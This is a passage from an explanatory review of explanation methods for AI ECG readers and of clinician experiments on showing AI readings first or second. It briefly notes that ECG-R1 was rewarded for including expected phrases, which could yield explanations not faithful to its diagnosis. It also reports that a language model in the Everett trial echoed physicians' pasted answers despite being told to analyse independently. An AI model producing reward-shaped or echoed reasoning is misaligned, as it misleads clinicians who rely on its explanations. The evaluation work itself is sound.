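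The problem comes largely from multiplying by the voltage, as the formula for integrated gradients does. Gumpfer and colleagues also tested a correction that uses only the voltage's sign, +1 or −1. With this correction, layer-wise relevance propagation put 63.8% of its colour on the ST segment for the same network and ECGs. The two maps can't both be faithful. The corrected one is more plausible, but Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't establish that it is closer to what the network used. They didn't test any rhythm diagnoses, so we don't know how well the correction would work for AF.

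### Do the maps follow the model?

Arends and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by comparing 12 methods in the *European Heart Journal – Digital Health*. They used 873,710 ECGs from a Utrecht hospital and trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, including AF, with different random starting weights.

Each ECG was a median beat, a representative heartbeat that software makes by aligning and merging all the beats in a recording. The man's 13 irregular beats would become one beat without a P wave. The AF networks therefore could not use the gaps between beats and must have relied on the shape of the merged beat. Still, the mean AUROC, the chance that an ECG with the diagnosis scores higher than one without it, was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

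| Experiment | What Arends and colleagues changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between methods | The method, for the same network and ECG | Correlations ranged from below 0.10 to 0.96 within families of related methods, and were low between families |
| Consistency | The network's random starting weights | Correlations between maps ranged from 0.29 (Guided Grad-CAM) to 0.82 (SmoothGrad) |
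| Dependence on the model | The trained weights, replaced with random ones layer by layer | Most maps lost all resemblance to the originals; those from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not |
| Importance of the marked points | The 30% of points with the strongest colour, replaced with noisy estimates from their neighbours | AUROC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and 0.92 for Grad-CAM |

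The plain gradient and SmoothGrad produced similar maps, as did most of the methods that compare the ECG with a baseline, such as integrated gradients. The maps from Grad-CAM and related methods mostly differed even from one another. The man's cardiologist could therefore see quite different maps depending on which method the manufacturer chose. These differences don't prove that a particular method is wrong, because the methods measure different things.

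The consistency results can also be read in more than one way, because two equally accurate networks can use different features, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Still, a hospital that received a retrained version of the same software might find that the explanations had changed even though the accuracy had not.

The last two experiments test faithfulness most directly. Disturbing the points that SmoothGrad marked lowered the networks' AUROC to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. For the plain gradient, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP, it fell to about 0.65, and for most of the others, including integrated gradients, to about 0.75. Grad-CAM did worst, since disturbing the points it marked barely lowered the AUROC. SmoothGrad did best on this test, but its maps still partly resembled the originals when Arends and colleagues randomised all the weights of an AF network.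 A network with random weights has learned nothing about AF, so some of the pattern must come from elsewhere, probably the trace itself. They ran this check on only one AF network because it took so much computation.

SmoothGrad's results also show how far faithfulness and plausibility can diverge. In Gumpfer and colleagues' comparison, it put slightly less of its colour on the ST segment in ischaemia than random colouring would, though that comparison used different networks and data.

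The result of disturbing the input depends on how large the altered pieces are, what replaces them, and whether one tracks the score for the predicted or the correct diagnosis, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Replacing points with zeros can produce a signal unlike any in the network's training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Arends and colleagues replaced points with estimates from neighbouring ones to reduce this problem, but noise on the man's flat line could still look like a P wave, or like more of the trembling typical of AF.

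Another approach is to check whether the map marks the right heartbeat. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) tested 11 methods this way, using ECGs with a label for every beat. The check works for an extra beat among normal ones, but not for AF, where the whole rhythm is abnormal and there is no single beat to mark.

Maps may also be least faithful when the network misses a problem, which is when clinicians need them most. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) reports a median faithfulness score of 0.698 for heartbeats that a network correctly flagged as at risk and −0.092 for those it missed. The faithfulness score closely followed the network's risk score. If the network had missed the man's AF, a map of its evidence for AF would probably have done little to explain why.

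### Reference ECGs

A prototype network makes the explanation part of the calculation. It compares the patient's ECG with reference ECGs, the prototypes, and computes its score from the similarities. In Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, an encoder turns each one-second stretch of the trace into a list of numbers. Each prototype is a list of the same kind, taken from a real training ECG with the right diagnosis, and its activation aₖ is its highest similarity to any stretch of the new ECG. The network then computes

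score = σ(c + Σₖ wₖaₖ)

where the weights wₖ and the constant c come from training and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The man's cardiologist would see one second of his ECG marked, next to a matching second from another patient with AF.

These similarities determine the score, so the explanation is faithful in a way that a saliency map may not be, but it is incomplete. For a dataset with 71 diagnoses, Song and colleagues used 14 prototypes per diagnosis, and each score can draw on all 994, so they caution that the displayed prototypes are not the only evidence. The display also doesn't show what makes two stretches similar. The encoder may have matched them on a feature that a cardiologist would ignore, such as noise.

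This version of the method suits AF poorly, because one second contains only one or two of the man's beats, too few to show that the rhythm is irregular. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and point to an earlier design, ProtoECGNet, which has separate prototypes for rhythm.

ProtoSSL's main innovation is to learn its prototypes from unlabelled ECGs and assign them to diagnoses afterwards. To find out whether people could understand these prototypes, Song and colleagues asked seven final-year medical students to judge explanations for 20 ECGs. Five ECGs showed heart attacks affecting the front wall, five left bundle branch block, five right bundle branch block and five extra beats from the ventricles. The students also saw explanations from a network that had learned its prototypes from labelled ECGs, and did not know which network had produced each explanation.

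The seven students considered 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of the other network's. They found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches with the patient's ECG convincing, compared with 67.9% of the other network's. The p-value was 0.0156 on both questions, the lowest possible in this test with seven people, so every student must have rated ProtoSSL higher on both. The students agreed much less about individual explanations, with a score of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

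Song and colleagues included only ECGs that both networks had read correctly, so the study tests whether the explanations convince people when the reading is right. It does not test whether they help anyone catch an error. An explanation that is just as convincing when the reading is wrong would do harm. In the case of the woman of 70 whose extra atrial beats the software mislabelled as AF, a prototype network that made the same mistake could show her doctor a genuine AF ECG in which one second looks similar to hers, and the doctor might well be persuaded. The students also preferred the explanations of ProtoSSL, the less accurate network, whose average AUROC across all diagnoses in the dataset was 0.881, compared with 0.900 for the other network.

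### The smallest change that flips the reading

A counterfactual explanation is an altered ECG that the network would read differently. Software searches for the smallest change to the original trace x that brings its AF score below the threshold, say 0.5, and the changed trace is called x*. For the man, x* might have a small P wave before each QRS complex. If that edit alone lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.4 while the gaps stay irregular, the network depended heavily on the P waves. A saliency map could hardly have shown this.

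Beck and John mocked up a display with the recorded ECG, a version that the network would classify as normal, and an average trace for the predicted arrhythmia. All five clinicians they consulted preferred a saliency map.

An unrestricted search for changes that flip the reading tends to find ones that are too small to see and mean nothing to a cardiologist. Developers therefore use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic ECGs, to keep the altered trace believable. But P waves and a regular rhythm usually go together in real ECGs, so the generative model may add both at once, and the cardiologist can't tell which of them flipped the reading.

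The result also depends on how "closest" is defined. If distance is measured in voltage, adding a low P wave is a small change and moving a tall QRS complex by a tenth of a second is a large one, so the search would favour adding P waves even if evening out the rhythm would work just as well. Arends and colleagues consider counterfactuals a promising alternative to saliency maps but did not test them, and they note that the reliability of counterfactuals depends on the generative model.

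### Features with names

A model can also base its score on features that a cardiologist can name and measure. For AF, these could be the share of beats with a P wave and the irregularity of the gaps between beats. Suppose the model starts from −0.9, then adds 2.1 for the absence of P waves and 1.4 for widely varying gaps. The total of 2.6 corresponds to a score of 0.93. This explanation is complete because nothing else went into the score.

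One weakness of this model is that its measurements can be wrong. If noise hid the man's P waves, the explanation would correctly state that the model had found none, even though they were present. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that marks the waves with a neural network and then applies textbook rules. On a public test database, the program found every QRS complex without false detections, but 6.3% of the P waves it marked were not P waves. A cardiologist can check a claim about P waves against the trace. Another weakness is that, like older ECG software, the model can use only the features that somebody thought to include.

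Factor models learn their features instead. One network compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers, called factors. A second network redraws the beat from these factors, and a simple model uses them to make the diagnosis. Developers find out what a factor means by raising and lowering it and watching how the redrawn beat changes. But one factor might both shrink the P wave and widen the QRS complex, so any name they give it may fit only partly. A factor model of single beats also can't represent the man's irregular rhythm.

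Concept tests look for named features inside an ordinary network. Researchers collect ECGs with and without, say, irregular gaps between beats, find the direction in the network's internal values that best separates the two groups, and measure how the AF score changes along it. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) combines such tests with saliency maps. Concept tests could help show whether the score depends on shape or timing, provided the two groups don't also differ in something else, such as heart rate.

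### Written explanations

A language model could tell the man's cardiologist, "Irregular rhythm without P waves, consistent with atrial fibrillation." This names the features and gives the reasoning, which no map does. But these are the textbook signs of AF, so a language model given only the label "AF" could write the same sentence.

*Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a system close to this arrangement. A classifier makes the diagnosis, Grad-CAM produces a map, and a language model writes a report from these and the ECG image. Every prompt includes a guide based on textbooks and clinical guidelines. The guide should make the report's general statements about AF more accurate, but it does not ensure that those statements are true of the patient. Given the woman's mislabelled ECG, the language model might report missing P waves because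 the guide lists them under AF. Even if the report described her trace correctly, it would come from a second model that has no access to the computation behind the classifier's diagnosis.

Other developers tie the text to measurements. *CARE-ECG* (2026) first represents the ECG as a series of biomarkers, then estimates the diagnosis and writes the text. It is also meant to answer counterfactual questions, such as how a shorter QT interval would change the risk.

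In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name on 30,000 worked explanations. A conventional program first measured heart rate, intervals and wave heights beat by beat, and a language model then turned the measurements into explanations that follow a textbook procedure. After training ECG-R1 on these, the researchers rewarded it when its text contained the expected pieces of evidence. It scored 80.29 for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 74.70 for GEM, an earlier ECG model, and 31.48 for the general-purpose GPT-5.1. Four cardiologists who reviewed 100 cases rated the factual accuracy of its explanations at 4.34 out of 5, compared with 3.89 for GEM.

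These results suggest that the explanations are more accurate and more plausible, but they don't establish that the explanations are faithful to the model. The measuring program supplied the training examples, but ECG-R1 has to produce its own figures when it reads a new ECG. The reward was based on whether the right phrases appeared, which can happen even if the diagnosis didn't depend on them. The same language model wrote the training explanations and produced the automatic scores, though Jin and colleagues repeated the grading with a different model.

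Oh and colleagues tested whether language models can justify their diagnoses, using more than 6,400 ECG samples and 17 diagnoses. A model first answered a yes-or-no question about the diagnosis. It then had to choose a relevant criterion, determine whether the ECG met it, identify the leads, waves and measurements that showed this, and decide whether the evidence was sufficient. It repeated these steps for every finding the diagnosis required. On one of the two datasets, ECG-R1 answered the first question correctly 85.86% of the time but completed every step correctly only 6.42% of the time. The best result of any model was 6.84%, by Gemini 3 Flash, or 11.28% when Oh and colleagues forgave premature or mistaken decisions along the way.

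The test is strict because a single error ends the chain, and ECG-R1 had trouble with the unfamiliar answer format. But most models chose suitable criteria and then failed to find the evidence in the trace. Many general-purpose models did little better than chance on the initial question, but were right about 75% to 92% of the time once they were given the correct findings. They could use findings to reach a diagnosis but could not reliably identify those findings on the ECG. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better.

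A cardiologist can check a sentence such as "no P waves" against the man's ECG and reject it if it is false. Even if it is true, the cardiologist still doesn't know whether the missing P waves affected the score of 0.93. Testing this would take the same kind of experiment as for a map, adding P waves to the trace to see whether both the sentence and the score change.

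## Does it help to show the AI's reading first, or to add a reason for it?

Only tests on clinicians can show whether an explanation improves diagnoses and when it is best to show the AI's reading. The reading may mislead clinicians who see it before studying the ECG, but those who see it afterwards may already be attached to another answer. An experiment in Siena, Italy, tested both the order and the explanation on ECGs. Readers did far better when they saw the AI's reading first, and the explanations made little difference to their accuracy. Experiments on other medical tasks have mostly found much smaller effects of order, and some have found the opposite.

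### The Siena experiment

Cabitza and colleagues recruited 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists at the University Hospital of Siena to read 20 ECGs in an online questionnaire. A cardiologist had picked the ECGs from a public collection, and the collection's diagnoses served as the correct answers. Each ECG came with a short description of the patient.

The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set its accuracy. It gave the right diagnosis for 14 of the 20 ECGs (70%), slightly better than similar doctors had managed in an earlier study. The cardiologist who chose the ECGs also wrote an explanation for each of the AI's diagnoses, but the researchers told the readers that the system had generated these explanations. A companion paper, *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), gives an example in which the explanation for a diagnosis of AF was "absence of P waves and irregularities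 in the frequency of the QRS complexes".

Eight of the 20 explanations (40%) were deliberately wrong or did not quite fit the case. All five explanations for the simple ECGs were correct, but four of the nine for ECGs of medium difficulty and four of the six for difficult ones were not.

The researchers randomly divided the readers into two groups with similar expertise. The 21 human-first readers typed in their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They could revise it after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and again after seeing the explanation. The 23 AI-first readers saw the AI's diagnosis together with the trace before giving their own, and could revise it after seeing the explanation. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses at each step, where "novices" are the less experienced readers. The margins of error are between 3 and 8 percentage points.

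| Group | What the readers had seen | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first | The trace alone | 45% | 66% |
| Human-first | The trace, then the AI's diagnosis | 63% | 68% |
| Human-first | The same, then the explanation | 67% | 69% |
| AI-first | The trace with the AI's diagnosis | 83% | 82% |
| AI-first | The same, then the explanation | 82% | 82% |

The difference between the two orders was large and statistically significant (p < 0.001). A randomly chosen reader from the AI-first group would be more accurate than one from the other group about 95% of the time.

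In the human-first group, the AI's diagnosis helped novices a lot but barely helped experts, and both ended up slightly below the AI's 70%. The AI-first readers beat the AI by 12 or 13 points, achieving a complementarity that the cardiologists in the EchoNext study did not.

### How did AI-first readers beat the AI?

To score 82%, a reader has to get 16.4 of the 20 ECGs right on average. Even a reader who accepted all 14 of the AI's correct diagnoses would need to get 40% of the six ECGs that the AI misread right. But in Novotny and colleagues' experiment in Brno, cardiology fellows agreed with a correct suggestion about 90% of the time. At that rate, an AI-first reader in Siena would have had to get 63% of the misread ECGs right to reach 82%.

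The novices' score is especially hard to explain. To reach 83%, they had to correctly read at least 43% of the ECGs that the AI misread. Novices in the other group, working alone, got 45% of all the ECGs right. So the AI-first novices would have had to accept almost every correct AI diagnosis and, when the AI was wrong, do about as well as if they had never seen its answer. If the AI's mistakes fell mainly on difficult ECGs, as the bad explanations did, they would have had to do better on those ECGs than novices working alone.

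An AI's diagnosis could help readers even when it is wrong. In the case of the 70-year-old woman whose extra atrial beats the software mislabelled as AF, a novice who would have missed the rhythm problem altogether might see the label, look for P waves to check it, and find them. But automation bias can lead readers to accept a wrong label, and experiments with wrong suggestions have usually found that this effect is stronger.

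Missing answers might also account for part of the result. Cabitza and colleagues collected 1,352 responses, but would have collected 2,180 if all 44 readers had answered at every step (21 × 20 × 3 + 23 × 20 × 2). Some readers may have stopped early, and they would have seen a more accurate AI. The first five ECGs all came with a correct diagnosis and a correct explanation, so that readers would not lose faith in the AI at the outset, but the AI was right on only nine of the remaining 15. A reader who stopped after 12 ECGs would have seen an AI that was right about 77% of the time. That reader could have scored 82% by correctly reading every ECG the AI got right and less than a quarter of those it got wrong. Early stopping would therefore explain some of the gap between the readers and the AI, but it would explain the gap between the two groups only if AI-first readers stopped sooner.

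The run of five correct diagnoses may also have affected the readers' behaviour. Both groups saw it, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself. But it gave the AI-first readers good reason to accept the diagnoses that followed, and readers whose software made a mistake on the first morning might have treated its diagnoses differently.

The researchers measured unaided accuracy only in the human-first group. They assigned readers at random, so the groups probably didn't differ much in skill. But nobody knows which ECGs the AI-first readers would have read correctly on their own, so it is impossible to calculate how often the AI caused or prevented an error. The experts in that group still misread 18% of the ECGs, and the AI may have caused many of those errors or none.

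### Did the explanations help?

The explanations had no statistically significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.081). In the human-first group, novices gained four points after seeing them and experts gained one. In the AI-first group, novices lost a point and experts stayed the same.

Even the novices' four-point gain may not be due to the explanations, because each explanation came with another chance to revise. A doctor who looks at an ECG again may notice a mistake without an explanation. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that got the second chance but no explanation. They also mixed good explanations with bad ones, so the benefit from the good ones could have cancelled out the harm from the bad.

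With an explanation, human-first readers corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right, but they also gave up more of their correct answers when it was wrong. Both changes were statistically significant. The explanations seem to have made these readers more willing to follow the AI in general, but no better at judging when to follow it. Accuracy still rose slightly because the AI was right more often than not. With a less accurate AI, the same shift could have lowered accuracy.

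Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases like this, in which an explanation that should help has no effect or does harm. In a parallel experiment, 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right on 80% of them. They were again more accurate overall when they saw the AI's reading first (p = 0.033), and that advantage came mostly from scans with a Grad-CAM map. Among human-first readers, the less experienced scored 84% without a map and 73% with one, and the more experienced scored 85% and 80%. AI-first readers scored between 81% and 86% with or without a map. None of the differences between individual conditions was statistically significant.

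The companion paper examines what the Siena readers thought of the explanations. They rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each one was, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a quality score. The readers also rated their trust in AI for ECG reading before and after the experiment. The correlation between perceived quality and trust was 0.71 after the experiment. The correlation with trust beforehand was 0.27, which could be due to chance.

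*Painting the Black Box White* takes this as evidence that explanations influence trust. However, coming to trust the AI could also have led readers to rate its explanations more highly. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the explanations' effect on trust from that of the diagnoses. Novices rated the explanations higher than experts did, and only the novices' trust in AI rose significantly.

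These ratings barely distinguished correct explanations from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect explanation, the correct one would have the higher rating only about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Yet readers who gave higher ratings changed their diagnoses more often after seeing an explanation (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation was 0.52 for changes from wrong to right and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong, though the latter could be due to chance.

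Readers changed their diagnoses significantly more often when the AI's diagnosis was correct, and most often when its explanation was correct too. But the correctness of the explanation made no clear difference by itself. It seems that readers could judge to some extent whether a diagnosis fitted the trace, but gained little from judging the explanation for it.

A cardiologist wrote all the explanations, and there was no model whose reasoning they could reflect. The experiment therefore tested how doctors respond to competent medical prose that is sometimes wrong. Doctors might respond similarly to such prose from a language model. The results are weaker evidence about saliency maps, and no evidence about whether doctors would benefit from an explanation that revealed what a real classifier had used.

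### Why might the order matter?

Cabitza and colleagues expected that seeing the AI's diagnosis first would bias readers, as earlier studies with lay people had suggested. They offer several possible reasons for the opposite result but tested none of them.

One possible explanation is that people cling to an answer once they have committed to it. A human-first reader who has typed "normal rhythm" may resist the AI's reading if it differs and stop thinking if it matches. An AI-first reader has no earlier answer to defend. Responding to another interpretation might also prompt this reader to make better use of it, or to compete with it.

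Another possible reason comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. Human-first readers may form a quick impression and then fail to reconsider it properly when they see the AI's diagnosis. For AI-first readers, the AI's diagnosis may replace that quick impression, leaving them to do the analysis. Cabitza and colleagues also note that cardiologists have long worked with ECG machines that print a diagnosis, which could make them better than lay people at handling advice that comes first.

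Attachment to one's first answer could explain why the human-first experts gained so little from the AI, but not why the AI-first readers were correct on so many of the cases the AI got wrong. The idea that the AI's diagnosis frees readers to think analytically could explain that, but the researchers did not record how readers reasoned or how confident they were at each step.

Evidence from the same research group suggests that readers can be strongly attached to their first answers. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in MRI cases where the reader was wrong at first and the AI was right, the odds of keeping the wrong answer were 6.94 times the odds of accepting the correction. These are probably the knee readings from the earlier experiment. If so, they also show that strong attachment need not produce a large order effect, because without the maps,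 radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's reading did as well as those who saw it first.

### Has anyone else found such a large effect?

Several groups have compared showing trained clinicians the AI's answer first with showing it after they have reached their own, though not on ECGs. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 physicians on written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used 82 difficult endocrinology cases and a language model that looks up medical literature. Five physicians saw the model's answers after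 making their own diagnoses, and six others saw them from the start.

| Experiment | AI-first | Human-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabitza and colleagues, ECGs without explanations | 82–83% | 63–68% | 70% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, X-rays of dogs | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Everett and colleagues, written cases | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues, written endocrinology cases | 45–62% | 48–56% | 57% |

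The percentages can't be compared between rows. Everett and colleagues, for example, gave points for reasoning and next steps as well as diagnosis. But the gap between the two orders was 14 to 20 points in Siena and only one to three points in the two other experiments that assigned participants to an order and report an average for each.

The three-point difference that Everett and colleagues found could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first, so an effect as large as the one in Siena is very unlikely for that task. On the final diagnosis and proposed next steps alone, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (p = 0.026). As in Siena, the researchers measured unaided performance only in the human-first group.

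In the trial, human-first physicians pasted their own answers into the chat together with the case, and these answers apparently influenced the language model's second opinion, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. The model's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of the human-first cases examined, compared with 3% when the model went first. An ordinary ECG classifier doesn't have this problem because it receives only the trace, but a language model that reads ECGs could have it if clinicians told it what they thought.

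Fogliato and colleagues' accuracy figures are not very informative, because only about 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who marked every finding as absent would have scored 93%, more than either group of radiologists. The rates at which radiologists reported findings are more useful. The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence was at least 60%. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for human-first radiologists. The AI's confidence was almost the same on both sides of the threshold, so the flag itself must have caused much of the jump, and it had more influence on the radiologists who saw it from the start.

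On the findings where experts seldom disagree about the right answer, this influence made AI-first radiologists two points more accurate when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and four points less accurate when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). If these figures held for other AIs, showing the AI's reading first would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right more than about two-thirds of the time. The figures are too imprecise to set an exact threshold, but they suggest that showing the reading first should have made little difference with an AI that was right 70% of the time, like the one in Siena.

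Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's reading changed their answer only about 5% of the time when the AI disagreed. This fits Cabitza and colleagues' idea that people cling to their first answers, but it could also reflect the effort of rechecking 33 findings, which is much more work than reconsidering a single ECG diagnosis.

Huang and colleagues found the reverse. Physicians who saw the AI's answers second ended up agreeing with them more closely (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88) than those who saw them from the start (0.29 to 0.75). But the groups were tiny, the researchers did not assign physicians to them at random, and only one group included residents, so the difference may have come from the people rather than the order.

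A larger experiment in dermatology found no effect of order on final accuracy. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs. The human-first group answered alone and then with the AI. The AI-first group answered with the AI and then reconsidered with the AI's advice hidden, so both groups had two attempts and the same information. Their final accuracy differed by two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about nine points in favor of one group to five in favor of the other. Among 623 members of the public, who had to tell moles from melanomas, the difference was half a point.

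Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as clear evidence for having the human answer first, because more people were "deferential" when the AI went first, meaning they were right only where the AI was right. Among physicians, the deferential share rose most, by 19 percentage points, in those who also saw explanations from a language model.

That is weak support for such a firm recommendation. The experiment had eight conditions with about 19 physicians in each, so 19 percentage points is three or four people. The measure is also crude. The AI was wrong on only two or three of each physician's 12 photographs, and physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. About three in four would therefore have got all of those photographs wrong even if they had ignored the AI. Among the public, deference increased by 8.4 points, which could be due to chance.

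### Evidence for human-first

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* contradicts the Siena result most directly. In its experiment, physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis, less accurate when it came with the case, and least accurate with no advice. Physicians who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice went through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and benefited more from good advice that contradicted them.

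Cabitza and colleagues' explanation would predict the opposite, since they supposed that giving a first answer makes people defensive. Thinking aloud may partly explain the difference. A physician who has to give reasons for a diagnosis may more easily notice when the AI's reasons are better, whereas the readers in Siena only had to type in a diagnosis.

*The Devil's Advocate* suggests that the best order depends on the difficulty of the case. Thirty experienced physiatrists (specialists in physical medicine and rehabilitation) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, sometimes before seeing the AI's reading and sometimes after. Making their own diagnosis first led to useful reflection on cases of medium difficulty but could lower performance on difficult ones. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, because senior experts may feel that an AI that contradicts their stated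 judgement is challenging their authority. Seeing the AI's reading first provoked less resistance but risked automation bias on simpler cases.

The Siena results fit this account only partly. In the human-first group, experts gained 2 points from the AI's diagnosis and novices gained 18, as expected if experts resist contradiction more. But the gap between the human-first and AI-first groups was also larger for novices (20 points, compared with 14 for experts), even though novices have less authority to defend.

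Earlier studies suggest a similar trade-off. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which reviews several of them, reports that people decide faster and feel more confident when they see the AI's advice first. When they make their own judgment first, they follow the AI's mistakes less often, but experts also make less use of its advice when it is more accurate than they are.

Together, these experiments give no good reason to expect a gain of 14 to 20 points from showing the AI's ECG reading first. Only the Siena experiment used ECGs, so the effect could be specific to ECG reading, but it could equally be specific to those 20 traces and that simulated AI. The size of the effect will remain very uncertain until someone repeats the Siena experiment with a real classifier and measures both groups' unaided accuracy.

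*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, compared ways of using AI across four medical tasks. It found that showing the AI's reading first was best only for ECGs, with an accuracy of 82%. That figure matches the Siena result and probably comes from the same readings, so the paper does not independently confirm it.

For MRI scans, X-rays and endoscopy, the best arrangement hid the AI's answer from clinicians. If the AI disagreed with the first clinician, a second one read the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the majority decided. Accuracy was 87%, 89% and 85%, respectively. Hiding the AI's answer prevents automation bias in individual clinicians. But every disagreement needs a second clinician, so part of the gain may come from having two people read the difficult cases.

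### Using human-first as a check

Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend that hospitals use the human-first order when they introduce an AI, and again for short periods at regular intervals. A hospital that records clinicians' diagnoses before they see the AI's reading can check whether their skills are declining, how often the AI changes a diagnosis, and whether those changes are for the better.

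Cabitza and colleagues made such a count for their human-first readers, and report that the AI led them to change about three readings in 20, with just under half of these changes leading to a mistake. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. If almost half the changes had been for the worse, the group as a whole would have gained only a point or two, yet novices gained 18.

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's reading seems to add only a modest amount of time. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in time between the two orders. In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six human-first participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically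 significant.

For ECGs, a human-first check also means hiding the diagnosis the machine normally prints on the trace. A short period may not be enough to measure automation bias, since a good AI seldom misreads an ECG that the clinician reads correctly. If the AI is right on 95% of ECGs and clinicians working alone would get half of the rest right, the hospital would need about 4,000 human-first readings to collect 100 such cases.

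## What kind of help do ECG readers want, and what kind improves their readings?

A hospital choosing an ECG tool has good reason to ask doctors what they want, because they can ignore software they dislike. It also needs to test the tool, because the help doctors like may not make them more accurate. In interviews, clinicians have asked for accurate readings, highlighted waves and advice only on request. In experiments, a correct written diagnosis produced the largest gain. It is less clear whether highlighting helps by itself, and the one ECG experiment that included advice on request did not report its effect separately.

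### What clinicians ask for

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 clinicians from English hospitals and general practices for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*. Most did not trust the readings their ECG machines print. One called them "wildly inaccurate", another "dangerous", and several had learned in training to ignore them. A junior doctor recalled being "terrified" when a machine reported a serious heart attack that the doctor could not find on the trace.

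Doctors who say they ignore the printed reading may still be swayed by it. In Novotny and colleagues' experiment in Brno, fellows agreed with 31% to 42% of wrong suggestions. Chiu and colleagues found that physicians at Cedars-Sinai left more than two-thirds of the software's drafts unchanged, though many of these drafts were presumably right.

The interviewees were much more hopeful about future AI than about the software they already had, and they seemed to regard the two as different kinds of thing. Most said they would not need to know how the AI reached its answer as long as it was highly accurate. "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less," said one emergency doctor, who already had too much to attend to. A few wanted explanations so they could learn the AI's weaknesses or reassure patients.

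These answers depend partly on the researchers' definition of explainability, which required that a person could understand every step the algorithm took to produce its output. A doctor could easily want to see a reason on the screen without needing to understand every step. The interviewees did like the example they saw, an ECG with cool colours for a normal QT interval and warm colours for a long one.

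Even if the AI meets the condition of being accurate, a doctor can't tell from its average accuracy which readings are wrong. Software that is right on 95% of ECGs is still wrong on one in 20. Highlighting may not help either. One interviewee said that a coloured segment "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws", which would include wrong conclusions.

The clinicians disagreed about whether AI should name a condition or only highlight abnormalities, such as a raised ST segment. Some were uneasy about software diagnosing a patient from the trace alone. But one doctor worried that highlighting one part of the trace would lead readers to neglect the rest. The clinicians also wanted to be able to switch AI features on when they needed them. Many feared that younger doctors would lose skills if AI always gave them the answer.

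The interviews are better evidence of the range of clinicians' views than of how common each view is, because the researchers recruited participants through mailing lists and word of mouth. The researchers were also developing the algorithm behind the coloured ECG, which may have made the interviewees more polite about it.

All five clinicians in Beck and John's survey preferred a saliency map to a counterfactual display, but this is weaker evidence of what clinicians want. Several found the counterfactual display unclear because its example of an arrhythmia did not look realistic, and one thought it would become chaotic with many leads. A better drawing might have changed some of their minds. The clinicians didn't read ECGs with either display, so the survey can't show which one would improve diagnosis.

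### Marked segments or a written diagnosis?

In *Tell Me or Show Me?* (2025), Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues measured which kind of help physicians preferred and how accurately they diagnosed ECGs with each. They asked 23 physicians at the University Hospital of Würzburg, with an average of four years' experience, to diagnose nine ECGs from a teaching website. Each physician read three ECGs without help, three with the relevant segments marked in colour, and three with a written diagnosis, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers prepared the help themselves but told the physicians that it came from a very good, though imperfect, algorithm.

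| | Trace only | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy, from 1 to 5 | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

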